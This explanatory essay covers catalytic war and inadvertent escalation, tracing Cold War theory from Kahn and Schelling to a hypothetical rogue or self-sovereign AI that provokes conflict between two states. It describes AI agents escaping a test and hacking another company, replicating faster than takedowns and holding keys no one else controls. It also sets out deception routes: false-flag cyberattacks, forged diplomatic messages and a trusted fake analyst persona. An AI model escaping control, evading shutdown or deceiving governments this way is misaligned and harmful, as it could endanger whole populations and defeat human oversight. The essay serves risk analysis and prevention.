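# Catalytic war and inadvertent escalation triggered by a rogue AI

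## How a third party can start a war between two others

A catalytic war is a war between two states, or a sharp escalation of a crisis between them, that a third party deliberately causes. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction between other substances and is itself unchanged. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would act as the catalyst between the United States and the Soviet Union, but none ever did. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) argues that the third party could now be an AI system that no government or company directs.

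The basic case has three actors. States A and B are rivals. C acts, A blames B, A responds, and B answers the response.

Suppose that a company in B has built an AI, C, and has lost control of it. C breaks into a data centre in A to get the computing power it needs to keep running. The break-in brings down a network that also carries data from A's air-defence radars. That same week, troops from A and B are facing each other across a disputed border. A's officers see their radar screens go blank, A's investigators trace the intruding code to B, and A's leaders conclude that B is blinding them before an attack. They order a missile strike on the headquarters of B's military hackers. B's leaders, who did not order the break-in, consider the strike unprovoked and fire back.

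### Where the chain can break

For C's act to end in war, four things have to happen in turn: detection, blame, response and counter-response. Any of them may fail.

A has to notice the outage and interpret it as an attack. If engineers attribute it to a software fault and restore the radars within an hour, A has nobody to blame.

For war to follow, A must then hold B responsible. Attribution is the work of finding out who carried out an attack and who, if anyone, ordered it. A can identify the attacker correctly and still be wrong about who ordered the attack. Its investigators may establish that the intruder was an AI from B, while its leaders, afraid and under pressure, may believe that B's government was running it. Blaming B for what C did alone is misattribution. An attacker can also encourage this mistake with a false flag, an attack disguised as someone else's work.

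Once A blames B, it still has to choose a response. It could protest, impose sanctions or expel diplomats, and B could tolerate any of those, but B can hardly ignore the missile strike.

Finally, B has to hit back. Unlike A, B knows that it ordered no attack. It can open a private channel to A, share what it knows and offer to help find C. Or it can take A's strike for unprovoked aggression, as the accused state does in a false-flag scenario from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. The same article describes a worse variant, the "double-sided catalytic attack", in which the third party hits both states and leads each to think that the other did it. Both governments then have a grievance, and each is likely to think the other's truthful denial is a lie.

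The chance that C's act leads to war is the product of the chances at each link, each taken on the condition that the earlier links held:

$$P(\text{war}) = P(\text{detection}) \times P(\text{blame}) \times P(\text{response}) \times P(\text{counter-response})$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, raising the chance that each of the four links holds from 50% to 90% raises the chance that the whole chain completes from about 6% to about 66%. A crisis is dangerous because it can raise several of these probabilities at once. As the Modern War Institute article argues, leaders who already assume the worst of a rival are less likely to check carefully who was behind a cyberattack. They also have forces ready to use.

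### Five ways a war can start or spread

Strategists sort wars by what the people who began them intended.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A state knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain | Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, hoping to strangle Britain's war economy |
| Inadvertent | A state acts on purpose but does not expect its opponent to see a line crossed | UN forces drove into North Korea in 1950, and China entered the war |
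| Accidental | A machine fails or someone makes a mistake | German bombers hit London in error in August 1940, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night |
| Unauthorised | Someone under a state's command acts without orders | Someone fired at Lexington in 1775, on neither commander's order, and the American Revolutionary War began |
| Catalytic | A third party acts in order to set two states against each other | The Cold War fear that a small nuclear power would draw the superpowers into war |

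Some writers use these terms differently. *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (Barrett, 2016) calls a nuclear war "inadvertent" when it begins because one country mistakes a training exercise, a weather phenomenon or a malfunction for an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls escalation accidental when a state did not intend the act, which may result from a malfunction, human error or incomplete control over its own forces. Unauthorised acts therefore count as accidental. Escalation is inadvertent when the state intended the act but did not know that it crossed an adversary's red line. This finer distinction is more useful for AI, because an AI can plan an act carefully without knowing how a general staff will interpret it.

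The radar outage fits several labels. In the version above, C wanted computing power, and the blank screens were a side effect. C broke in deliberately but did not expect anyone to see the break-in as an act of war, so from C's side the escalation is inadvertent. From the side of B's government it is accidental, because nobody in authority ordered anything. A's missile strike is deliberate but based on a false belief. If C had instead cut the radar data in order to make A attack B, the war would be catalytic, even though every event on the ground would be the same.

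One way to test whether an AI intended a war, without asking whether it is conscious, is to ask whether C would have chosen the same act if its planning had not included the prediction of a conflict. If not, C intended the war; otherwise the war was a by-product. A middle case arises when C predicts that a war is likely but goes ahead because it wants the computing power anyway. Panda defines catalytic war by a third party's deliberate actions and adds that the third party acts because it has something to gain from the conflict. In the middle case, C acts deliberately, but not because it would gain from the conflict.

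A's leaders cannot see any of this in the first hour, and knowing it would hardly help them. The labels matter more for prevention. A state can deter a deliberate attack by threatening to punish it. Threats do little against inadvertent escalation, where the remedy is to make sure the other side knows which actions would count as escalation. They do nothing against mistakes, which better equipment and procedures can help prevent. A rogue AI makes deterrence harder because A's threats are aimed at B, which is not the one acting.

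### What counts as a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system taking consequential actions that neither its developer nor any government ordered or controls at the time. It need not be malicious or rebellious, and it can be an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) that goes too far with its task. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a real case in which models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped the test and broke into another company, Hugging Face, which went to the police before it knew whose models they were.

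Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejects the word "rogue" for that case. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Woodward has a point about the connotations, but the chain from C to war depends on whether someone ordered what C did, not on whether C has turned against its makers. Nobody at OpenAI ordered a break-in at Hugging Face.

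A self-sovereign AI is one that pays for and extends its own operation without human involvement. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that such an AI works without real-time human oversight, gets and spends its own resources, can move or copy itself between computers, and changes its methods when conditions change. They describe four levels of development leading to it.

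At level 1 the agent can use software tools, but a human sponsor pays the bills and can end it by shutting down the process or revoking its credentials. At level 2 its expected revenue covers its costs,

$$E[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

where $R$ is what it earns over some period and $C_{\text{op}}$ is what it spends in that period on running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It is still tied to one host, though, and whoever shuts down that host stops it, however much money it has. Level 3 removes this weakness. The agent starts new copies of itself faster than others can take them down,

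$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

and the line of copies survives the loss of any one of them. At level 4 it also rewrites its own strategies and code to keep going as platforms and markets change.

An AI can be rogue without being self-sovereign, and self-sovereign without being rogue. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on self-sovereign AI, classes the OpenAI agents as rogue but not sovereign because their weights (the numbers that make up the model) stayed on OpenAI's own machines, where someone could have shut the agents down. The essay also allows for self-sovereign AIs that earn an honest living and should not be called rogue. In the chain, an AI going rogue makes an incident possible, and self-sovereignty makes the incident harder to stop or attribute to anyone.

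Attribution is difficult partly because two different states may be connected to the same AI: the developer state, where it was built, and the host state, where it is running. In the invented example, C might have come from a company in B and rented its servers in a third country, D. Investigators in A who follow the network traffic would reach D first. D's government may never have heard of C, while B's government may know the model well but have no idea where it is. A self-sovereign AI could have many hosts at once; Hyperdimensional describes hypothetical groups of agents that spread themselves across dozens of cloud providers. A could then correctly link the AI to several states and still not know who gave the order.

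### Why this is not the problem of AI in nuclear command

Much of the writing on AI and nuclear war concerns AI that a state installs in its own nuclear command, rather than AI acting as a third party. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect the United States to use AI mainly to interpret warning data and support decisions, and to some extent to update target lists, while its commanders insist that humans will keep the final say over nuclear use. If such a system misled its operators, the fault would lie in the state's own equipment, and any escalation would be accidental.

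C is outside that machinery. Panda makes the same separation and notes that a self-sovereign AI might never need to touch a nuclear system. An AI is a third party if the state did not give it its job, so one that broke into a warning network from outside would still be a third party, whatever it did there. The distinction matters because a government's promise to keep humans in charge of every launch, though worth having, would not have helped in the story of A and B, where humans made every decision to fire.

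### How much time a government has

The blame and response links are easier to break if A can safely wait, which depends partly on A's weapons. Nuclear powers watch for incoming missiles with early-warning systems. In the American system, satellites detect the heat of a launch and ground radars track the missile in flight. Saltini and colleagues explain that the system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat. This rule guards against false alarms, such as the one a Soviet satellite system produced in 1983.

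The US missile warning system cannot rule out false reports. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. The instruction divides warning into detection (picking out a launch from noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies) and notification (telling the command centres). All three can produce anomalous reports, and according to the instruction, the potential for these "can never be eliminated". In a regional war, where shorter-range missiles have short flight times, commanders choose the fastest possible warning and accept more false reports.

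A missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles within that window, after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. The United States keeps this option and calls it "launch under attack". Confirming the attack and launching the missiles in time take up most of the half hour, and Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president has two to three minutes at best to decide. Nobody can recall the order afterwards if the alarm proves false.

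Governments feel pressure to use that window because they fear losing their missiles on the ground. A second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and still be used in reply, eases that pressure. Missile submarines at sea are the standard example. A government that trusts its second-strike force can wait to learn who attacked, or whether anyone did. Waiting is riskier for governments without that trust, and Horowitz and colleagues expect them to be the most willing to accept risky automation as well.

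Entanglement further reduces the time leaders have to decide. Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, networks and bases, so harm to one looks like an attack on the other. The radars in the example were for detecting aircraft. If the same network had also carried warnings of nuclear missiles, A's leaders would have had to consider whether B was about to launch. An AI looking for spare computing power would have had no reason to know what else the network carried.

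### Three views of the danger

Panda thinks that an autonomous AI could set two nuclear powers against each other and that the possibility is near enough to plan for. Others expect haste and error to do more harm than any deliberate scheme. Horowitz and colleagues, who wrote before such agents existed, pointed to the pressure to fight at machine speed and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. Sceptics doubt that states would be drawn in at all. There is some historical support for this view, as CNAS (2024), a research institute in Washington, finds few wars that began without political leaders authorising them. The three groups disagree about whether an AI would ever have a reason to want a war, whether the attacked state could identify the attacker before it had to respond, whether it would believe that an AI had acted alone, and what leaders do when they cannot be sure.

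## The Cold War theory of catalytic war and its critics

By the end of 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all tested nuclear weapons. American strategists called the next country to do so the "Nth country". In *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, the engineer Jerome Wiesner wrote that the superpowers already had enough nuclear explosives to kill each other several times over, and that the spread of such weapons to other nations "only adds to the nightmare". Each new owner could have an accident or a disobedient officer, or could deliberately act as a catalyst.

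According to *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018), the small state that strategists had in mind was China, although China did not test a nuclear bomb until 1964. Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, explained the motive. If the two superpowers wrecked each other, the country that had provoked them would be the least damaged of the three and would gain relative power.

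### What the catalyst stood to gain

Such a plot needs a government reckless enough to try it and two great powers nervous enough to be deceived by it. Kahn described both in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in passages collected in Wohlstetter (2010), *Herman Kahn*. Kahn wrote that new powers were becoming richer and more technically competent, and that one of them might be "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all".

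The superpowers were nervous because striking first carried an advantage. If each could destroy most of the other's forces on the ground, each had a reason to shoot first and knew the other did too. Kahn thought that even a minor crisis or accident could then set off a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", which could itself lead to war. American vulnerability would tempt the Soviets to attack, but it would also frighten them, because the Americans, knowing they were exposed, might attack first to protect themselves. Kahn was writing about accidents in general, but by his reasoning a catalyst could start a war just by causing one.

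The physicist Donald Kobe (1962) formalized the idea two years later in *A theory of catalytic war*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The theory uses five sets of figures for each country. According to Hayes, these are matrices, or tables of numbers, for suspicion, retaliation, destruction, casualties and the utility of catalytic war, which together define how each state ends up. The suspicion matrix, for example, could record how strongly each country would suspect each of the others after an attack of unknown origin.

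A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers that are not Kobe's, is enough to show how Kahn's motive works. Suppose that the great powers A and B each have 100 units of power and that the small nuclear state C has 10. C secretly explodes a bomb in A. Leaving aside the damage from that one bomb, the possible results are these:

| Result | A | B | C | C's share of all power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
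| Nothing follows | 100 | 100 | 10 | 4.8% |
| A and B fight, and C is unharmed | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20% |
| A and B fight, and fallout ruins half of C | 20 | 20 | 5 | 11% |
| A discovers the culprit and destroys C | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| A and B fight, and one of them also destroys C | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Let $p$ be the chance that A and B fight while C escapes unharmed, and $q$ the chance that A discovers and destroys C instead. Otherwise nothing follows. C's expected share goes up if

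$$p\,(20 - 4.8) > q \times 4.8, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 0.31\,q$$

On this measure the plot is worth trying even if C is three times as likely to be destroyed as to succeed. Few governments would take that risk, because most care about surviving as well as about their share of world power.

The bet gets worse with more realistic figures. If fallout from the war between A and B ruins half of C, $p$ has to exceed $0.75\,q$. If A and B each hold back a few missiles for C, a successful plot is as fatal to C as a failed one, so no odds make it attractive. The superpowers' arsenals grew fast enough in the 1960s to make this last case the realistic one.

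### Schelling's answer to mischief

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the most useful early analysis, the economist Schelling (1960) asked why a false alarm, an accident or a third party's mischief should ever lead to war, but hardly discussed the catalyst itself. He found that novelists had thought about the question in more detail than analysts had.

In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples and someone unknown bombs Tel Aviv. The Americans and British make threatening gestures at Cairo, Cairo responds by bombing Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Schelling thought this was perhaps too easy, because a plot with false alarms, misunderstandings, Nth countries and two large powers already planning a war is bound to end in war. He preferred *Red Alert*, the thriller later adapted into the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general tries to force the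 country into war. Near the end, the two governments bargain while the bombers are in the air. Schelling thought this was the part worth studying because it raised the question of what, apart from luck, determines whether an incident leads to war.

Schelling answered that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident or a plot can trigger a decision, but someone still has to make it. That person weighs the war that comes from striking now against the worse war that may come from waiting, if the enemy really is about to attack.

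Schelling made the argument in words, but it fits in one line. Let $S$ be what a country would lose in a war that it starts, $W$ what it would lose in a war that the enemy starts, and $p$ the chance, as its leaders see it at that moment, that the enemy will attack if they wait. If no attack comes, waiting costs nothing. Striking first then looks like the smaller loss when

$$S < p\,W, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{S}{W}$$

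If $S = 40$ and $W = 100$, the leaders will strike when they think an attack is more than 40% likely. In peacetime they might put the chance near zero, and a mysterious explosion would not raise it to 40%. In a severe crisis they might already put it at 30%, so the explosion would need to add just over 10 percentage points.

Whether a country can prevent this by frightening its enemy depends on what the enemy fears. If it fears retaliation for attacking, $S$ goes up and it becomes more patient. If it fears a devastating first blow, $W$ goes up instead. With $S$ still at 40 and $W$ at 160, the enemy will strike at anything above 25%. Many weapons add to both fears, so a build-up meant to deter an attack in calm times can make one more likely in a panic.

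Schelling's remedy was second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and so need not be launched early. $S$ rises if the enemy's missiles would survive a first strike, because starting the war then brings heavy retaliation. A country whose own missiles would survive could still retaliate after being hit first, so $W$ falls. With $S = 85$ and $W = 90$, the leaders would have to be about 94% sure of an attack before striking first made sense, and a third party would find it very hard to make them that sure.

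One side's ability to wait safely also benefits the other. B's main reason to fear a sudden attack from A is that A may panic. If B knows that A can safely wait, B has less to fear and can wait too, which in turn gives A less to fear.

Schelling accepted that early warning could partly replace survivability as a deterrent. But if a force relies on launch on warning, its commander must respond to an alarm by either launching, and risking a war started by mistake, or waiting, and risking the loss of the force. Commanders of submarines, hardened silos, mobile missiles and bombers already in the air do not face that choice.

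A force that is less likely to start an accidental war may still have more accidents. Bombers on constant airborne patrol may crash more often than bombers parked on a runway, but they cannot be destroyed on the ground, so a government that has them need not react at once to ambiguous evidence of an attack. Schelling therefore distinguished forces that are accident-prone from forces that are prone to accidental war. Kahn reported that when people had to choose between an invulnerable force with a 1% risk of accidental war and a force that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack, most chose the vulnerable one. By Schelling's reasoning, that choice carries a hidden risk, because a government with a vulnerable force may start a war in response to somebody else's accident.

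### What two governments can do after an incident

Schelling suggested that after "possible mischief by a third party", Washington and Moscow might not need to establish what had happened if each could verify that the other was not treating the incident as the start of a war. That is much easier to prove than the identity of an attacker, because a government can show within hours that its bombers are on the ground and its submarines in port, while an investigation can take months. Schelling wanted observers on call whom a government could invite to look at its forces and report home.

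If an incident frightens both sides into an extraordinary alert, standing down is hard even after both realise it was a false alarm. Whichever side relaxes first is briefly exposed to an enemy that is still ready to fire, but if neither relaxes, accidents remain more common and more alarming. Schelling proposed working out a schedule for relaxing together, and thinking it through before a crisis rather than during one. This matters for catalytic war because an act that fails to start a war can still leave both sides on alert, which would give a second act a better chance of starting one.

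A war can still be stopped after the first missiles land. Leaders who suspect that it began through an error or a trick may care less about revenge and more about ending it. Kahn similarly argued that presidents would realise, once their anger abated, that retaliation could not undo the damage. But leaders can try to end the war only if some of their forces and communications last for hours or days. If their forces are built to fire everything at once on a single order, they will have nothing left to bargain with.

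### Why the plot came to look unworkable

Catalytic war never became a leading concern of nuclear strategy. Strategists often mentioned it as an afterthought, behind deliberate attack and escalation from smaller wars. *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, published in 1985 by a Harvard project on avoiding nuclear war, still gave the subject a chapter, by the former RAND president Henry Rowen, but it was not the book's main message. According to Time, the book's "owls" held that the greatest danger was a launch by mistake or miscalculation, rather than too many missiles or too few. The New York Review of Books summarized the editors' reasoning: nobody could know how a nuclear war might be set off or controlled, so the West had to avoid any war with the Soviet bloc. Johnson (2021) revisited the idea of catalytic war in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* and noted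 that many considered it unworkable.

The simplest objection to the theory is that a country that tried to provoke a war between the superpowers would probably be caught and destroyed. Hayes writes that by the time China was testing its own weapons, either superpower could have retaliated overwhelmingly against it, and this soon calmed the fear. The theory also assumed that China's leaders were remarkably foolish, because China was about to have two nuclear enemies targeting its cities, and a trick that failed against one could bring in the other. The suspicion lost its remaining plausibility as China settled into keeping a small deterrent force and its nuclear rhetoric cooled after the Cultural Revolution.

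Almost all of this objection's premises concern human catalysts, mostly governments. It assumes that the catalyst has territory and a population that others can threaten, and leaders who want to keep them. A rogue AI has no capital city to target, and if it has copies on servers in a dozen countries, as a self-sovereign AI might, nobody can threaten it with a missile without threatening the host countries too. The premise that a war could harm the catalyst does still apply, because a nuclear war would destroy power stations, data centres and chip factories, which an AI needs at least as much as a government does. An AI might therefore have strong reason to avoid a nuclear war even if it had little to fear from being exposed as the cause. But neither risk would restrain an AI that does not foresee the war, like the one in the radar example that only wanted computing power.

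Another objection is that a single bomb would not resemble a superpower's opening attack. Kahn held that an attacker's first objective is to limit the damage to itself by destroying the weapons that could be used to retaliate. Schelling likewise doubted that the Soviets would want to use valuable weapons on American cities in their first strike. If a lone bomb exploded in an American harbour and left every American bomber and missile untouched, an American president would therefore have good reason to suspect someone other than Moscow.

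Schelling weakened this argument in a July 1961 memo, which President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a recent essay on Schelling's thought, recounts that the memo recommended using nuclear weapons, if at all, to send messages. It said the United States should be ready to explode one on Soviet territory to show resolve, and that what it destroyed would be incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw no natural end to such exchanges. If one side used three weapons, the other might use six, the first would answer with twelve, and eventually one side would seek the advantage of a full first strike.

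If superpowers plan to use single weapons as signals, a single weapon from an unknown source can be mistaken for a signal. The objection from scale is therefore strong when relations are calm but weaker in a crisis like Berlin, when each side is waiting for the other's next signal.

This objection depends on the catalyst's weapon being a bomb, not on the catalyst being human. An AI without warheads could not imitate a missile attack with real explosions, but the blank radar screens in the earlier example resemble the opening of an air attack, whoever caused them. The Cold War writers could assume that a small power's attack would look small, but officers who discover an intrusion into a military network may not know how far it goes.

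Schelling himself raised the remaining objection, that second-strike forces remove the hurry on which the plot relies. Governments had to pay for such forces, and in the late 1950s many people thought them unnecessary. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper that deeply influenced Schelling, disputed the views of a long list of public figures who believed that nuclear weapons had already produced a stalemate. One of them, the diplomat George Kennan, called the American concern about surprise attack obsessive. The paper replied that owning bombs was not enough for deterrence, because the bombs also had to survive an attack.

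This objection's premises all concern the state under attack, so it applies equally to AI and human catalysts. A president who can safely wait need not know in advance whether the culprit is a general, a terrorist or a piece of software. But the objection removes only a reason to launch nuclear weapons in a hurry, not the reasons to strike a hacking headquarters with conventional missiles, which is how the war between A and B began in the earlier example.

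Governments may also not want to look patient. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that Schelling recommended calm and risk-taking at about the same time. With one co-author he argued for arms control and mutual vulnerability, while in other books he advised leaders to exploit uncertainty, including through "the threat that leaves something to chance". The United States did both, signing treaties in 1972 that limited missile defences and long-range missiles while relying on nuclear threats to protect allies such as West Germany, where Soviet-led forces outnumbered its own. Such a threat works by suggesting that events might get out of control. A third party could take advantage of this, because a government that has spent months hinting that it might lose control will struggle to persuade its rival that it was not behind an unexplained attack.

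The same essay criticises Schelling and his colleagues for a simplistic reading of history, in which surprise attacks, accidents, uncontrolled escalation and arms races had brought about the world wars. If wars come mainly from political aims rather than from nervous armies, then survivable missiles matter less than Schelling supposed, but an outsider's trick should matter less too. A plot would then work best on two governments that already had reasons to fight, as in *On the Beach*.

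### The small state that calls in its patron

The political scientist Vipin Narang later applied the word "catalytic" to a strategy that small nuclear powers have actually used. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), he describes a catalytic posture, in which a weak nuclear state uses its weapons mainly to get the attention of a stronger patron, usually the United States. In a crisis, the weak state hints that it may reveal, test or even use a bomb. To prevent this, the patron steps in to protect it or end the crisis. A handful of weapons is enough, and they need not be ready to fire, because the intended audience is the patron rather than the enemy.

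Narang's cases are Israel from the late 1960s to about 1990, South Africa in the 1980s, and Pakistan from the late 1980s until shortly before its nuclear tests of 1998. South Africa had the most explicit plan. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened it, it would privately tell Western governments about the weapon, and if they still did not help, it would test the weapon or display it openly. The main episode in the Israeli case is the war of October 1973, when Israel seems to have put some nuclear-capable missiles on alert in the first days and the United States then sent a large airlift of conventional arms. Historians disagree about whether Israel meant the United States to notice the alert and how much it affected the American decision to send arms.

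Narang's catalyst wants help from one major power, its patron, and has to make sure that the patron knows exactly who is sending the signal. It would usually be happy for the fighting to stop, whereas Kahn's catalyst wants two major powers to ruin each other and has to stay hidden. Fear of exposure therefore counts heavily against Kahn's version but not against Narang's.

A larger war is still a danger, since the enemy may also have a patron. But the posture depends on a friendship between states, and that assumption does not hold for a rogue AI. No great power would risk a war to save runaway software unless it mistook the software for its own or an ally's.

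### The terrorist bomb

Hayes gives several reasons why the fear of catalytic war revived at the end of the Cold War. The collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly left new states with nuclear weapons on their soil, India and Pakistan built up their arsenals in quick succession, North Korea followed more slowly, and evidence emerged that terrorist networks were seeking a nuclear bomb. Americans and Russians discussed the danger of a third-party attack through diplomatic, military and private channels.

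In 2010 the strategic scholar Robert Ayson examined whether a terrorist attack could lead to a nuclear war between states. He concluded that it was "just possible" that such an attack, especially a nuclear one, could start a chain of events ending in a massive nuclear exchange. In one scenario he considered, the attacked country puts its forces on high alert, as any country would, and a rival mistakes this for preparations to strike, even though no one has been falsely accused of the attack. Hayes develops the same idea, arguing that each nuclear state will decide what to do partly by guessing how the others will see it, and that if the guesses differ, the errors will build on one another.

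The objection that defeated the Chinese version of the plot does not apply to terrorists, because a group with no territory is hard to threaten with retaliation and some of its members may expect to die anyway. Hayes therefore ranks nuclear terrorism as perhaps the trigger of inadvertent war over which governments have the least direct control. The scenario's weak point is that the group has to obtain a bomb, or enough radioactive material for a cruder device, without anyone stopping it. Hayes thinks that a small number of groups have the motive and possibly the capacity. He also counts lesser acts, such as making a credible threat or sabotaging a reactor or its spent fuel. A simultaneous cyberattack on critical infrastructure would multiply the harm.

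The difficulty of getting fissile material hinders terrorists and anyone else who needs a nuclear explosion, but it does not protect against an attacker that works through computer networks. Terrorists, like a rogue AI, have no territory to threaten, so the belief that every catalyst would fear retaliation was doubtful long before anyone worried about self-sovereign software.

Ayson's chain of events also does not require the terrorists to want a war between states. They may hate one country and never think about its rivals. If a nuclear exchange follows anyway, it is inadvertent escalation rather than catalytic war in the strict sense. In either case, the outcome depends heavily on timing. Hayes describes nuclear terrorism as a possible "ambush" of states already on a path to war, for example because a warning system is failing or one side has misjudged the other's show of force.

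Kahn's small state had to deceive two superpowers. Hayes counts nine nuclear states, three of which (the United States, Russia and China) target one another, and finds that most of them share few rules with one another. An incident between two of them can alarm a third, whose precautions then alarm the first two. Schelling's plan for two governments to reassure each other and stand down together would become much harder, since every pair would need its own assurances and no country could safely stand down until all the others did.

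## The case that an autonomous AI could set two states against each other

In the Cold War theory of catalytic war, the small states, and the terrorists who later replaced them, needed a nuclear bomb or at least some radioactive material. James Johnson, a scholar of international relations, thinks a third party no longer needs either. In the 2021 article that revisited catalytic war, Johnson argued that it was becoming easier for a non-state group to provoke two nuclear powers into retaliating against each other than to get its own bomb. Johnson's scenario involves people using AI, and Ankit Panda adds the possibility that an AI might use the same methods for its own ends. It is easier to defend the claim that an AI would have the means to do this than the claim that it would have a motive.

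### Cheap deception for human plotters

In 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. The report was false, but Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious. Johnson opens a summary for the Modern War Institute with this episode. With very little effort, whoever invented the story provoked a government into making a veiled nuclear threat. But the threat was only a tweet, and the two countries did not have forces on alert across a shared border.

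In one of Johnson's scenarios, two nuclear rivals, states A and B, are in a tense period when a third party floods social media and mapping sites with false satellite images of A's mobile missile launchers on the move. State B cannot tell whether the images are real, its generals press for action, and it strikes first. In another scenario, which needs no existing crisis, a government hires hackers to make a deepfake video of one country's commanders planning a surprise attack on a rival. The hackers leak the video into the rival's AI-assisted intelligence system, so that it reaches officers through a channel they trust.

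The same summary gives some reasons why experienced officers might fall for this. They have more data than they can check, and under stress people judge quickly and see what they expect to see. People also accept a fake more readily when it fits what they already believe, even if it is easy to debunk. Johnson thinks war could still be avoided, since software might expose the images in time or A might reassure B privately. An attack on the early-warning satellites and radars themselves is probably beyond most non-state groups for now, though Johnson expects AI to make it easier.

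Johnson developed the argument in *AI and the Bomb*. According to Arms Control Today's review, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), the book opens with an invented "flash war" in which China and the United States use nuclear weapons within two hours and nobody on either side can explain afterwards exactly what happened. Most of the book concerns inadvertent escalation of this kind, but it also describes how states without nuclear weapons, and even private groups, could start a catalytic war by using AI to turn the arsenals of nuclear powers against each other. Unlike Kahn's small state, which had to use one of its own bombs to start the war, Johnson's plotter needs none.

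If a government automated its launch decisions, setting it against another state would be even easier. An article in War on the Rocks, a site on defence policy, warns that outsiders could exploit such a system to start a nuclear war between their enemies, though it also says most leaders will probably avoid such extreme automation.

However cheap the tools become, a person still has to decide that a war between states A and B is worth the risk of being found out. Governments, at least, therefore still have reason to fear retaliation.

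### An AI with its own money

Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers the possibility that the third party in a catalytic war could be the AI itself, with no human directing it. In earlier work on AI and catalytic war, humans still gave the orders, and Panda had not seen anyone suggest this possibility in writing. His essay is subtitled "Humor me for a second", and he offers the idea for theorists to consider, not as a forecast. But he thinks that even one self-sovereign AI would open a new path to nuclear war.

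Simple agents with some of the necessary traits already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper on what happens to AI agents whose owners die, describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024. Its agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to pay their running costs, and create successor agents. They run inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor where an agent can generate its own cryptographic keys. Nobody else, including the person who launched the agent, can read those keys or sign transactions for it.

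Such an agent can be very hard to stop. In 2016, halting The DAO, a faulty program on the Ethereum blockchain, required a disputed change to the entire network. The protections that keep governments and companies from interfering with such networks also block anyone trying to switch off a dangerous agent.

Spore.fun's agents are a long way from starting a war. Many of their lineages have died out under market pressure, and the paper's account of the survivors is about tokens and exploiting platform rules, not radar networks. But a wallet that no one else controls and a social-media account that looks like a person's are the main tools needed for two of the routes Panda describes.

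Governments can ration the materials for a bomb, but they have no obvious way to do the same for such an AI. Panda explained why in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, and physics largely determines how much of them a bomb needs, so inspectors know what to count. Nobody can name the equivalent amount of computing power for a dangerous AI, because data, training methods and design also matter. Private firms make and distribute the chips, whereas states have always kept weapons material to themselves.

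### Five routes to a crisis

None of Panda's routes requires the AI to access a nuclear weapon or the systems that control one. Each route makes at least one of the four steps in the chain (detection, blame, response and counter-response) more likely.

In a false-flag cyberattack, C attacks A and leaves evidence that points to B. Unlike most intruders, C needs A to notice the attack, so it has to damage something that matters. The evidence has to survive A's scrutiny until A decides how to respond, and B has to have a plausible reason to attack at that moment. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) contrasts this with a nuclear attack, which nobody could expect to commit anonymously, since satellites detect missile launches and laboratories can trace nuclear material. The paper warns that AI could make confident attribution impossible. But even if a perfect forgery convinces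 A that B is responsible, A may still not use force, since governments have tolerated a great deal of hacking.

Forged messages between governments affect response and counter-response. In the story of the blank radars, B's best hope was to contact A privately and deny the attack. If C has broken into a poorly protected channel, it can send A a threat in B's name instead. Panda notes that the forged message could also be a calming one. If A read that B was standing down and then saw B's troops still advancing, A would conclude that B had lied to gain time. This route requires both governments to rely on a channel that C can enter and to act without confirming the message some other way, such as a telephone call between people who know each other. A forgery could do harm even after A discovered it, because A would have reason to doubt the next genuine message.

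### The analyst who has never been wrong

Panda's most original route begins long before any crisis. C sets up an online account and poses as an amateur analyst of B's missile forces. The work is good enough that journalists cite it and A's intelligence officers follow it. Then, in a crisis, the account publishes invented but consistent evidence that B has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base. A's officers take the report seriously, conclude that they have less warning time than they thought, and put their own forces on higher alert. The false report makes a strong response from A more likely, and also a strong counter-response from B if B sees A's alert as preparation for an attack.

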